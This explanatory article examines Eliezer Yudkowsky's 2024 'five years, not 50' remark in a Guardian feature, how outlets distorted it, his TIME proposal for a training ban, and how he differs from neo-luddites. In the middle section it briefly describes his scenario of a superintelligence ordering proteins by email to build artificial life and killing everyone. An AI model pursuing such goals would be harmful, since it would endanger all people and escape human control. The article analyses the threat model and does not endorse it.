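# Tom Lamont's 2024 Guardian feature and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "five years, not 50" remark

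## What did the feature report, and what exactly did Yudkowsky say?

On 17 February 2024 the Guardian published a long feature by Tom Lamont about people who distrust artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that build it. Some are neo-luddites, who claim the right to refuse technology that harms workers or the public and take their name from the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. Others, including the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, think AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky told Lamont that humanity's remaining timeline looked more like five years than 50, and the Guardian put the estimate in its headline.

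This section relies on outlets that quoted the feature, not on the Guardian's own page. The longest extracts are in *'Luddite' Tech-Skeptics See Bad AI Outcomes for Labor*, a post on the technology news forum Slashdot, and *Humanity's remaining timeline?*, an entry on the law and technology blog beSpacific.

### Lamont, Yudkowsky and the other interviewees

Lamont is a feature writer and novelist. He became one of the founding writers on the Guardian's Long Read desk in 2015, according to his publisher Hachette's author page, *Tom Lamont*. The piece is set in January 2024, when he went to meet what he called "luddites, doomsayers, disruptors and other AI-era sceptics" to learn why they thought as they did and what they would change. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, Lamont writes that Yudkowsky takes things slowly for "a novice like me".

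Yudkowsky, then 44, was self-taught and had attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Its first purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Within a few years he came to worry that future systems would be far more capable than people and dangerous to them, and the institute turned to studying that danger. Lamont calls him an academic and "once a founding figure" in AI's development. Both descriptions are generous, since Yudkowsky made his name with theories about how to make advanced AI safe and with essays on rationality, not by building AI systems.

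MIRI was changing course when Lamont interviewed Yudkowsky. That same January, it announced that its priority would now be public communication and policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. This shift helps explain why Yudkowsky spoke to a general feature writer, though it is no reason to think he exaggerated.

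Most of the other interviewees came from podcasting, art and left-wing writing about technology:

- Nick Hilton, who told Lamont "I feel things fraying", hosts a podcast called The Ned Ludd Radio Hour. Hilton, in *The Right to Work*, its first episode, promised listeners a weekly dose of "tech scepticism, cynicism and absurdism".
- Molly Crabapple, a New York artist, argued that bosses had made up the image of the luddite as a stupid worker.
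- Edward Ongweso Jr, a journalist, co-hosts the podcast This Machine Kills, which Counterfire, a left-wing British website, places in a new wave of left-wing tech analysis that began in 2020.
- Jathan Sadowski, his co-host, is a senior lecturer at Monash University in Australia. Sadowski, in *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, examines whom the machinery of capitalism serves and when people ought to take it apart.
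- Riley Quinn is the showrunner of another podcast, Trashfuture. He warned Lamont that talk of agile, forward-thinking tech is often code for dodging labour regulations.
- Nate Bethea, Trashfuture's producer and one of its hosts, said that people with a financial stake in the status quo will always paint opposition to tech as irrational.
- Alistair Stewart campaigns with Pause AI, a group that wants governments to agree a pause in AI development. Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* credits him and a fellow campaigner with launching the group's first UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

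Of these seven, Stewart sounds the most like Yudkowsky. In the Camden New Journal's *Watch out! The robots are coming*, he called AI "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change". Judging by the extracts, the others talked mainly about work, money and power. Lamont singled out Yudkowsky as the most pessimistic person he spoke to.

### The remark, phrase by phrase

Yudkowsky prefaced his estimate with the condition "If you put me to a wall and forced me to put probabilities on ...", and introduced the estimate itself with "I have a sense". This wording marks it as a rough impression he was reluctant to give, not the output of a model.

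Yudkowsky mentioned probabilities but then gave several numbers of years and no percentage. By contrast, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". Hinton named an event, a probability and a deadline, so a reader knows what he was asserting and how strongly. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, but nothing in Yudkowsky's wording indicates that "five years" is one.

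Yudkowsky said that "our current remaining timeline looks more like five years than 50 years". Taken literally, this means only that the remaining time is closer to five years than to 50, which allows a wide range of figures. The cutoff depends on how one measures closeness. By subtraction, it is the midpoint, (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5 years. By ratio, it is the square root of 5 × 50, or about 15.8 years, which is as many times larger than five as it is smaller than 50.

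Ratio is probably a better guide than subtraction to what a speaker means by such a phrase, since 50 is ten times five and the contrast is in scale. Even by ratio, a person who expected the end in 12 years could have used the same words, because 12 is 2.4 times five and 50 is more than four times 12. A person who expected it in 20 years could have used them only if closeness is measured by subtraction. Counted from the January interview, the midpoint between five and 50 years falls in late 2039 by ratio and in the middle of 2051 by subtraction. Most people would not take either date from a headline with "five years" in it.

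His next sentence is more specific: "Could be two years, could be 10." That runs from early 2026 to early 2034, which would exclude the hypothetical 12-year forecaster if the limits were firm, but he probably didn't mean them to be. "Could be" gives examples of what would not surprise him, and he did not say how likely he thought an answer outside them was. Still, the range fits the comparison well, because five is near its middle when measured by ratio (two and a half times two, and half of 10). The most natural reading of the two sentences together is a best guess of around five years, with a factor of two or so of uncertainty either way. That is much more specific than the comparison alone, but much less specific than "five years". It is also far from "two years", the low end of his range, which several headlines went on to use.

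There is also the small word "current". A timeline that is current can change, and Yudkowsky's policy proposals, discussed below, suggest he meant it.

In the quoted words, Yudkowsky does not say what happens when the time runs out. Lamont explains that by "remaining timeline" Yudkowsky means the time "until we face the machine-wrought end of all things". Lamont had the rest of the conversation to go on, and there is no sign that he got it wrong. "Remaining" would also be an odd word for anything other than time left. But the explanation is in Lamont's words, not Yudkowsky's, and it is a little vague. To "face" the end might mean to die, or to be confronted with the machines that will do the killing.

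The film comparisons are also Lamont's. In beSpacific's extract, "Terminator-like apocalypse" and "Matrix hellscape" directly follow his explanation, and neither phrase is in quotation marks in the original. The two films also depict different outcomes, since the machines in *The Matrix* keep people alive and farm them rather than driving them extinct. Lamont's phrase for the killers, "rebellious self-aware machines", is another of his interpretations, and it changes the argument. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, base their case on AI that pursues the wrong goals very capably. A system could do that without rebelling against anybody, and their list of key points does not mention self-awareness.

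Yudkowsky offered his own image of "an alien civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than us". At that speed, the aliens would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. He also told Lamont not to imagine one artificial brain in one box. There would be lots of boxes, and in Lamont's paraphrase almost too many to dismantle, even if people decided to try. If people could not switch such a system off once it was running, they would have to act before anyone built it.

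### Three claims inside one number

A statement about how long humanity has left combines at least three separate claims, about when superintelligence will arrive, whether it would kill everyone, and whether people will stop its development first. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and an argument against one does not refute the rest.

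MIRI's own publications separate the question of when superintelligence will arrive from the question of what would follow. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to become more capable than any human, but are openly uncertain about when. They then say that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That claim is conditional, and its truth doesn't depend on how soon the technology arrives. Their last key point is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. MIRI (2024), in its end-of-year update, likewise called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international government effort to suspend the most advanced AI research.

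The chance that AI has killed everyone by a given date is roughly the product of the probabilities of the three claims: that nobody stops development, that superintelligence has arrived by then if nobody does, and that it kills everyone once it exists. This assumes that the killing follows quickly. As an invented example, suppose a person puts the chance of arrival within ten years at 80% if development continues, the chance that nobody stops it at 98%, and the chance that superintelligence would be lethal at 95%. The product is about 74%. A colleague who agrees on the first two figures but puts lethality at 10% gets about 8%. So two people with the same timeline for superintelligence can have very different views about how long humanity has left.

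This is also why the remark is so easy to misread. For someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would be lethal and that nobody will prevent it, two of the three factors are close to one and barely affect the result. The time left for humanity is then almost the same as the time left until superintelligence. Yudkowsky does seem to think this way, which is presumably why he could speak of a single "remaining timeline". A reader who doesn't share both convictions can't use his number to mean the same thing.

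Yudkowsky told Lamont that "We have a shred of a chance that humanity survives," as quoted in HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024). TweakTown's *Experts warn how AI could destroy humankind in just two years* picked out the same phrase. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a later newspaper profile, opens with him telling its reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI was going to kill him. The remaining 0.5% is a fair translation of "a shred". But like the conditional claim, the percentage comes without a date, so it can't supply what the five-year estimate leaves out, which is how sure he is that AI will kill people by 2029.

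The phrase also doesn't specify how humanity might survive. Superintelligence could turn out to be harmless, or people might never build it. MIRI's shift in strategy that winter suggests the latter. Its staff had largely given up on making such systems safe in time and had put what little hope they had into getting governments to halt the work.

Yudkowsky wanted an immediate stop to development, with a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had used the same threshold in an open letter that month, when it asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. In an article for Time magazine, best known for its passage about airstrikes on data centres, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium.

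Yudkowsky campaigned for a ban on training stronger AI systems, which makes sense as a way to save lives only if the danger comes from systems that nobody has trained yet. If governments enforced the ban, superintelligence would not arrive on the schedule he had in mind, and the five-year estimate would no longer apply. Superintelligence might still arrive eventually, because researchers could find ways to get more out of the same computing power, or somebody could cheat. The estimate therefore describes what he expected if development continued, and he thought it unlikely that anybody would stop it.

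## How did the remark change as it circulated?

Several outlets that repeated the remark quoted Yudkowsky almost in full but changed his meaning in the headline or the surrounding sentences. They all drew on Lamont's interview, so their coverage adds no evidence for a five-year estimate. It is useful only for showing what people who never read the feature were told about it.

### From a range to one figure

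The remark began to change on the day of publication, when HOLO headlined its entry "AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years". This is one of the milder versions, since five was the first figure Yudkowsky gave and the full quotation appears directly below the headline. But the headline omits his range of two to 10 years, and "anticipates" implies a settled expectation, when he said he would have to be forced to put a number on it.

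NewsBytes went further and called five years the most probable figure. Yudkowsky may well have meant that, but he did not say so. NewsBytes presented a reasonable guess about his meaning as part of his estimate.

UNILAD Tech, Breitbart and TweakTown all put the low end of Yudkowsky's range, two years, in their headlines. TweakTown's was "Experts warn how AI could destroy humankind in just two years", which added the word "just". Yudkowsky did say "could be two years", but he also said it could be 10, so a headline giving 10 years would have been equally faithful.

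TweakTown also attributed one man's remark to several people. Its article describes Lamont's interviewees as a "bunch of experts" and Yudkowsky as the most pessimistic of the researchers among them. Most of the others were podcasters, writers and artists, and none of the coverage reports any of them giving a date. The difference matters because agreement among several AI researchers would be some evidence for a two-year figure, whereas here one man had mentioned it as the low end of a guess. On a smaller point, Lamont wrote that there would be almost too many boxes of AI to dismantle, while TweakTown wrote that dismantling them all is impossible.

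The high end of the range also changed. Obozrevatel's *It will look like a hellscape from the Matrix* (2024), published four days after the feature, said the apocalypse would come "in the next decade at the latest". Yudkowsky had given 10 years only as an example, and Obozrevatel made it a deadline. Humanity's survival to 2035 would refute Obozrevatel's version but only count against Yudkowsky's. The site's wording of the quotation also differs from the original throughout, as if someone had translated it into another language and back. It changed "our current remaining timeline" to "our current timeline", dropping the only word in the sentence that hints at what the years are counting down to.

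### Years until what?

Breitbart applied the range to the arrival of superintelligence, whereas Lamont had explained it as the time until the end of all things. Yudkowsky thinks the two dates are nearly the same, but the change affects what would prove him wrong. If a laboratory built superintelligence in 2029 and everyone were still alive and well in 2040, Breitbart's version of the forecast would have come true and the feature's version would have been badly wrong.

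Obozrevatel kept the apocalyptic meaning of the remark but attributed Lamont's imagery to Yudkowsky. It reported that he "believes" in a Terminator-style apocalypse or a hellscape from *The Matrix*, and put both phrases in quotation marks. TweakTown was vaguer, writing that "the two were discussing" how long humanity had before either scenario. Yudkowsky had already described what he feared in an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023. He imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build artificial life forms. He added that the danger does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Lamont's own narration nevertheless referred to "self-aware machines", so some of the distortion was in the feature before anyone retold it.

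Even a reader who knew the arguments well could misread the remark. In an online discussion of the case for AI doom, a commenter cited the feature and asked why Yudkowsky was nearly certain that superintelligence would arrive in the immediate future. Someone replied that he doesn't say that. The commenter agreed and added a note explaining that it was the commenter, not Yudkowsky, who had combined near-certainty with a five-year timeline.

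The commenter combined two statements that Yudkowsky did make. In the TIME article, he wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being to die shortly afterwards. He is close to certain of this, but he gave no year, and he wrote of the thresholds along the way that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when". The closest he came to a date was an email from his partner about a child, Nina, who had just lost a tooth, and the fear that she would not get the chance to grow up. The second statement was the loose estimate of timing he gave Lamont a year later. The commenter applied the confidence of the first statement to the date in the second, though Yudkowsky expressed near-certainty about a near date in neither.

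The difference is large. Someone might be 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and give it an even chance of arriving within five years. If they also assume that nobody will stop it, they should put their chance of dying from it in that time at about half (0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495).

As a result, the commenter's objection to Yudkowsky also missed his point. The objection concerned AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game go within about a day by playing against itself. The commenter argued that self-play worked so quickly because go has clear rules and every game ends with a winner, so the program always got clear feedback on how well it had done. Without such feedback, the path to superintelligence is much less certain. This is a fair argument about when superintelligence will arrive, but Yudkowsky could accept it and remain just as sure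 that superintelligence, once built, would be lethal.

### The airstrike passage

Retellings of the interview often added a line about the TIME article, and they differ more on that line than on the number of years. TweakTown wrote that Yudkowsky had called for airstrikes on data centres that train AI, while Obozrevatel wrote that he had called for a nuclear strike on them. Breitbart reported that he stood by a nuclear proposal, but UNILAD Tech reported that he would now choose his words more carefully.

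He had proposed an international ban, backed by force. The moratorium would cover every large training run, including those run by governments and armed forces. He would have exempted systems trained only on problems in biology, but was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that do the training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. Multinational agreements would keep the work from moving to another country.

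The airstrike comes last. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The strike would therefore apply only to a country that had stayed out of the agreement and was building what the agreement forbids. TweakTown mentioned none of these conditions. A reader of its article could easily conclude that Yudkowsky wanted the data centres that AI companies were already running to be bombed.

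In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He added that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He did not say who would fire first, and some journalists supplied that detail themselves. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. The headline is a blunt but defensible summary of his priorities, though his article does not call for that threat.

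Yudkowsky denied it on 31 March, two days after publication, in one of a series of notes on Twitter. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in response. He was asking them to accept the risk that the other country would start a nuclear exchange, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance because he thought a lack of clarity about intentions had led to both world wars. He granted his critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that threatening a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

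Such a threat might not work. It is hard to imagine the United States complying if China told it to close its AI laboratories or see them bombed. Yudkowsky answered that countries that truly believed a training run might kill their own people would carry out the strike anyway, so it was safer for everyone to know that beforehand. He called the plan a last resort and did not expect any government to adopt it.

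The text supports Yudkowsky's reading of it, but he overstated how clear this would be from any plain reading. He was writing for a general magazine, and he put an airstrike in one paragraph and a nuclear exchange in the next, leaving readers to work out who would launch the missiles. Most of them can't have seen his notes either, because those accompany copies of the article on other websites, which exist partly because TIME had put its own version behind a paywall in some countries. Lamont may have helped the nuclear version persist. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, he wrote that techno-pessimists such as Yudkowsky want people to confront dangers so vast that "our fingers are fumbling for the nuclear codes".

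UNILAD Tech and Breitbart do not contradict each other, since a person can regret a phrase and still support the policy. Given the March 2023 notes, Yudkowsky probably did both. The policy was to strike a data centre despite the risk of nuclear retaliation. Calling this a "nuclear proposal" is accurate only if the reader already knows that the other side would be the one using nuclear weapons.

### Who corrected what

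Yudkowsky answered misreadings of the TIME article within days, but none of Yudkowsky, MIRI, Lamont or the Guardian appears to have commented publicly on the wording of the five-year remark.

MIRI seems to have paid the feature little attention. In April 2024 it sent out its first newsletter since July 2022, with a list of media highlights from the period in between. The list opens with the TIME article, which was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, but omits the Guardian feature. The longer list of noteworthy coverage on MIRI's website omits it too, with no entries between January and March 2024. MIRI did list a July 2023 Guardian article to which Yudkowsky had contributed a short essay, so it was not excluding the newspaper. Omission from a selective list is not a disavowal, but it is weak evidence that nobody at the institute thought of "five years" as a forecast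 worth publicising.

The AI Futures Project did correct the press when journalists misreported its timelines. This forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed their dates back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and lists three kinds of error:

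- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. It had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario itself.
- Several papers, again including the Guardian, compared the group's old mode with a new figure of a different kind. The new figure was what its model produced with every input set to its median or, in the Washington Post, also the new median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors.
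- The group's website showed by default a forecast based on the inputs of his colleague Eli Lifland, and reporters took it for Kokotajlo's.

The mix-up of statistics made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and December 2030 in January 2026. Counting from the middle of 2028, as the group does when it has only a year to go on, his median moved by about two and a half years. Counting from the middle of 2027, the year in the scenario's title, gives three and a half. (The group has revised its forecasts since, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, covers an update from that autumn.)

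Most of this resembles what happened to Yudkowsky. The implied confidence about 2027 is the same fault as HOLO's "anticipates". NewsBytes mistook a number for a statistic that it wasn't, as did the papers that confused the mode with the median. Taking Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view is a little like attributing Lamont's film references to Yudkowsky. The group says its website had clearly stated whose inputs it was using, but it changed the default anyway to reduce confusion. It conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

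The group's list omits one fault: some headlines treated the arrival of powerful AI as the end of the world, the reverse of Breitbart's mistake. The Daily Mirror's headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", and those in the Guardian and Inc were also about humanity's destruction, but the dates under discussion were for AI milestones.

The group wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. But the group could at least set out its forecasts back to 2018, with a date for each, and let readers compare them with the newspapers. Yudkowsky had no such record behind his remark. He could have denied meaning "two years", but to explain what he meant, he would have had to come up with the probabilities he had been so reluctant to give Lamont.

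## Did Yudkowsky belong among the neo-luddites?

In a passage that Slashdot quotes, Lamont contrasts Yudkowsky with the neo-luddites, who "tend to focus on ground-level concerns". Employment comes first among these, because AI seemed to be causing the most pain there. The Guardian's headline, however, presented Lamont's interviewees as neo-luddites warning of an AI apocalypse, and it took its estimate from Yudkowsky.

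Slashdot's editors avoided the mix-up in their own headline, where they wrote that the sceptics foresee bad outcomes "for Labor - and Humanity". Others repeated it. The Digital Speaker's *When AI Dreams Turn to Nightmares*, a professional futurist's retelling, is subtitled "A Neo-Luddite's Call to Arms" and begins with Yudkowsky calmly forecasting humanity's end.

Whether the label fits him depends on what "luddite" means. In everyday speech the word is an insult for someone who fears technology or can't use it. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) quotes David Friedberg, a tech investor and White House adviser, dismissing the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". People who now call themselves luddites use the word in a different sense, taken from the history of the original Luddites.

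### What the Luddites fought for

The American tech journalist Brian Merchant wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites. He recounts their history in *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, a Current Affairs interview from January 2024, the same month Lamont was conducting his own interviews. In the Luddites' time, cloth workers were the largest group of workers in England outside farming. Most worked at home or in small shops, with machines they understood well. Factory owners began using new machinery to cut wages and replace skilled adults with cheaper workers, including children. The cloth workers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, or perhaps a tax on the machines. Parliament refused and scrapped the rules that had governed the trade. Unions were illegal, and the workers had no representative they could vote out. In 1811, after a crop failure and a trade embargo, they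 began smashing the machines with hammers.

The Luddites would first send a factory owner a letter, signed by the mythical Ned Ludd, stating how many of "the obnoxious machines" he had and giving him a few days to take them down. Many owners complied and went back to paying the old rates. If an owner refused, the Luddites broke in, smashed those machines and left the others alone. The government sent tens of thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

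The machines the Luddites hated were often neither new nor impressive. In the podcast interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss the wide frame, which made cloth that less skilled workers could stitch into stockings. The seams soon came apart, whereas a craftsman knitted the whole stocking in one piece. Workers did want one new device, which would have counted the threads in a piece of cloth to prove its quality, but employers didn't want it because they would have had to pay for that quality. The Luddites said they opposed machinery "hurtful to commonality", and Merchant takes this as the test for technology today.

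The neo-luddites in the feature use the word in much the same way. Molly Crabapple told Lamont that a luddite looks at technology critically and rejects the parts of it meant to "disempower, deskill or impoverish" people. In the 2021 Monash Lens article *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, Jathan Sadowski points out that the gig mill, one of the Luddites' targets, had been in use for over a century. Inside a single factory, they might destroy one owner's machines and spare another's, depending on how each treated his workers. The neo-luddite movement he imagines would hold that no technology is sacred and that each is worthwhile only insofar as it benefits society, and it would use antitrust law as its tool.

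Discourse Magazine criticises this history, objecting that neo-luddite writers put too much weight on a "usable past". Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, raised the more practical difficulty that many people want the cheaper product. Bateman loves his neighbourhood's grocery co-op, which pays its staff decently, but it costs so much that he had started shopping at a supermarket he finds dehumanising. When he raised the same problem about translators and their customers, Merchant admitted that he had no answer.

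### Where Yudkowsky differs from them

The labour-minded critics and Yudkowsky fear different harms, and their arguments rely on different assumptions about AI. Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers. Illustrators and copywriters told him that they had lost the most work on internal presentations and company magazines, where a picture 60 or 70% as good will do. Managers can also use AI as leverage without replacing anyone, by reminding staff who might ask for a raise that it is available. These harms don't require very capable AI, whereas the danger Yudkowsky describes depends on AI far surpassing people. If AI stopped improving, that danger would recede, but the illustrators would still be short of work.

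They also disagree about the cause. Merchant says, "A robot is not coming for your job, management is." Sadowski goes further. In a review titled *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Forelle (2026) says Sadowski's book traces the harms of digital technology to capitalism itself, not simply to how anyone designs or uses particular systems. On this view, a change of ownership can turn a bad technology into a good one. Merchant can imagine a ride-hailing app that its drivers own, or an image generator trained on the work of artists who agreed to it and were paid.

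Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on who owns it. His 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "anyone" would include a workers' cooperative. He could agree with everything Sadowski says about capitalism and still expect a superintelligence built under socialism to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and the neo-luddites could each get what they wanted without solving the other's problem. Crabapple helped write a 2023 open letter urging publishers to restrict their use of AI-generated illustrations (Artnet News, *Molly Crabapple Has Posted an Open Letter by 1,000 Cultural Luminaries*). Merchant's favourite example of modern luddism is that year's Hollywood writers' strike, in which the writers refused to let studios use AI to create scripts. Neither the letter nor the strike would have stopped a laboratory from training a more powerful system.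 The training ban Yudkowsky proposed would have stopped that, but publishers and studios could have gone on using the AI they already had.

Merchant wants workers to have a democratic say over the technology they work with, and thinks union contracts are the place to start. He cites one that requires management to give notice before introducing AI that would seriously affect people's jobs. He says management broke it, and the dispute went to the US labour board. Sadowski wants public institutions to manage data as a collective good. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and MIRI's online resources for the book include a draft treaty. A treaty would leave the decision to governments and give workers no special standing.

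Yudkowsky is not a luddite in the popular sense either. As a teenager he wanted to create superintelligence himself, and Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that he started out "on the side of the machines". He has kept much of that enthusiasm. He and Soares answer no in MIRI's *Are you anti-technology?*, a question-and-answer page for the book. They champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If an invention endangers only customers who understand the risk, they think those customers should decide whether to use it. They treat superintelligence as an exception because its makers would be gambling with the whole species.

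On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders, a view that no neo-luddite in the feature would be likely to endorse. Their example is the coal that London burned to industrialise, which caused a lot of lung cancer. They think the world was better off once industrialisation was complete. Merchant calls the unregulated early decades of industrialisation, when the original Luddites were among the bystanders hurt, "an unmitigated disaster". When Bateman asked him if he was glad the Industrial Revolution had happened, Merchant found the question hard to answer and said that it could have gone differently.

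### Do extinction warnings help the AI companies?

Some labour-minded critics would also object to the grouping because they think talk of extinction helps the AI companies. Merchant argued in his Current Affairs interview that the fear works as advertising, because an AI capable of wiping out humanity would seem capable of writing a customer's marketing emails. In his view, it also distracts policymakers from more ordinary questions about wages, bias and surveillance. He called the extinction threat "a useful fiction" and said he did not think people needed to worry about it.

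In July 2026 he took a similar view of another speculative fear, that China will overtake the United States in AI. He told Bateman that this was "90% plus specious", a way for the industry to pursue deregulation or win contracts. He worries far more about what armed forces are already doing with AI. He argued that even a poor targeting system can get people killed, because officers can approve its suggestions without feeling responsible for them.

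Paris Marx, a Canadian critic who hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, disputed extinction warnings in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and the news outlet Zeteo published two essays on whether to believe such warnings. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors, and that the greater threat is the environmental harm caused by the companies themselves. Marx compares a superintelligence turning on its creators to a science fiction plot. The suspicion was widespread that autumn. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made a similar point in the business magazine Fortune, as did NVO's *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) for French trade unionists.

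The opposing essay in Zeteo, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), had appeared the day before. It starts from the same claim as MIRI's publications, that superintelligence, if built, would most likely kill everyone. Soares says that a weaker version of this view, which puts the chance at 10% or more, has become mainstream among AI researchers, and he points to employees who had quit or otherwise sounded the alarm in the past week. People who give up a job at a leading AI company are probably not trying to advertise it. Soares also asks, as Marx could have, why the companies don't just stop if they are so worried.

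But sincerity answers only part of the complaint. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), grants that Coxon and others like him believe what they say. He still calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it, which a sincere person can do as well as a cynic. He also argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that people who warn of extinction start by describing a regularity in its behaviour and end up treating that regularity as a cause that can produce new goals. This is a reasonable warning about loose language, but it doesn't remove the danger, since a chess program can win without having an inner life.

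The sales-pitch argument is much stronger against a chief executive than against Yudkowsky, who has no AI product to sell and wants governments to shut down the hardware that AI companies depend on. His warnings might still help those companies by making their products sound powerful, but that would be a side effect, and it has no bearing on whether he is right. On distraction, Merchant describes what policymakers were talking about but does not measure how much attention the other problems lost.

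Merchant's own example also complicates his argument. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company reinstated him within days. Merchant concluded that some board members had taken the danger to humanity very seriously all along, and that the industry would crush any safety measure that threatened its profits. Yudkowsky could easily agree with both conclusions.

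Tone is part of the trouble. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking Marx at a book talk why activists against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Wennerberg believes the safety researchers are sincere, but thinks they lose people by discussing the end of the world in measured terms, whereas nobody doubts the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates. Lamont's feature shows the same problem in its portrait of Yudkowsky, who rocks slowly on his office chair and explains "with real patience" that everyone will soon be dead.

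### The case for grouping them

Yudkowsky does share with the neo-luddites the important belief that advanced AI is not inevitable, though the companies often talk as if it were. Merchant says there is "no such thing as technological determinism", only choices that people make and others can contest. Yudkowsky thinks a halt is unlikely, but he would have no reason to campaign for one if he thought it impossible. Not everyone who fears extinction seeks a halt. According to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project regards simply shutting down AI development as unrealistic and prefers a slower, more careful route to superintelligence.

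Some of the historical parallels are closer than Yudkowsky's views on industrialisation would suggest. Like the Luddites, who chose which machines to break, he opposes one technology while championing several others. The Luddites sent a letter before they attacked, and he wanted governments to announce their intentions well before any airstrike on a data centre, which would literally be machine-breaking. A machine that killed everyone would also fit the Luddites' description of machinery "hurtful to commonality". One difference is that soldiers were sent to stop the Luddites, whereas under Yudkowsky's proposal soldiers would carry out the attack.

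One person can hold both sets of worries. The US senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of organised labour, hosted a panel in 2026 on the existential threat of AI. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, whose hosts wrote *The AI Con*, described this as the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism". Some critics of the industry evidently see holding both worries as a lapse rather than an alliance.

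If a neo-luddite is anyone who claims the right to refuse technology that harms workers or the public, Yudkowsky is one, because extinction would harm the public. But Crabapple and Sadowski use the word for a position on who holds power over technology and who bears its burdens, and his argument doesn't depend on either question. In their sense he isn't a neo-luddite, and the headline misled readers about what worried most of the other interviewees. None of the interviewees appears to have objected publicly to the grouping.

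## How does the estimate fit his other statements, and how has it held up?

By the time he met Lamont, Yudkowsky had spent about 25 years guessing when dangerous technology would arrive, and his earliest guesses were wrong. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) "no later than 2010". He thought it would kill everyone by default, so he wanted to build superintelligence first. In 2001 he thought his small team could create an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

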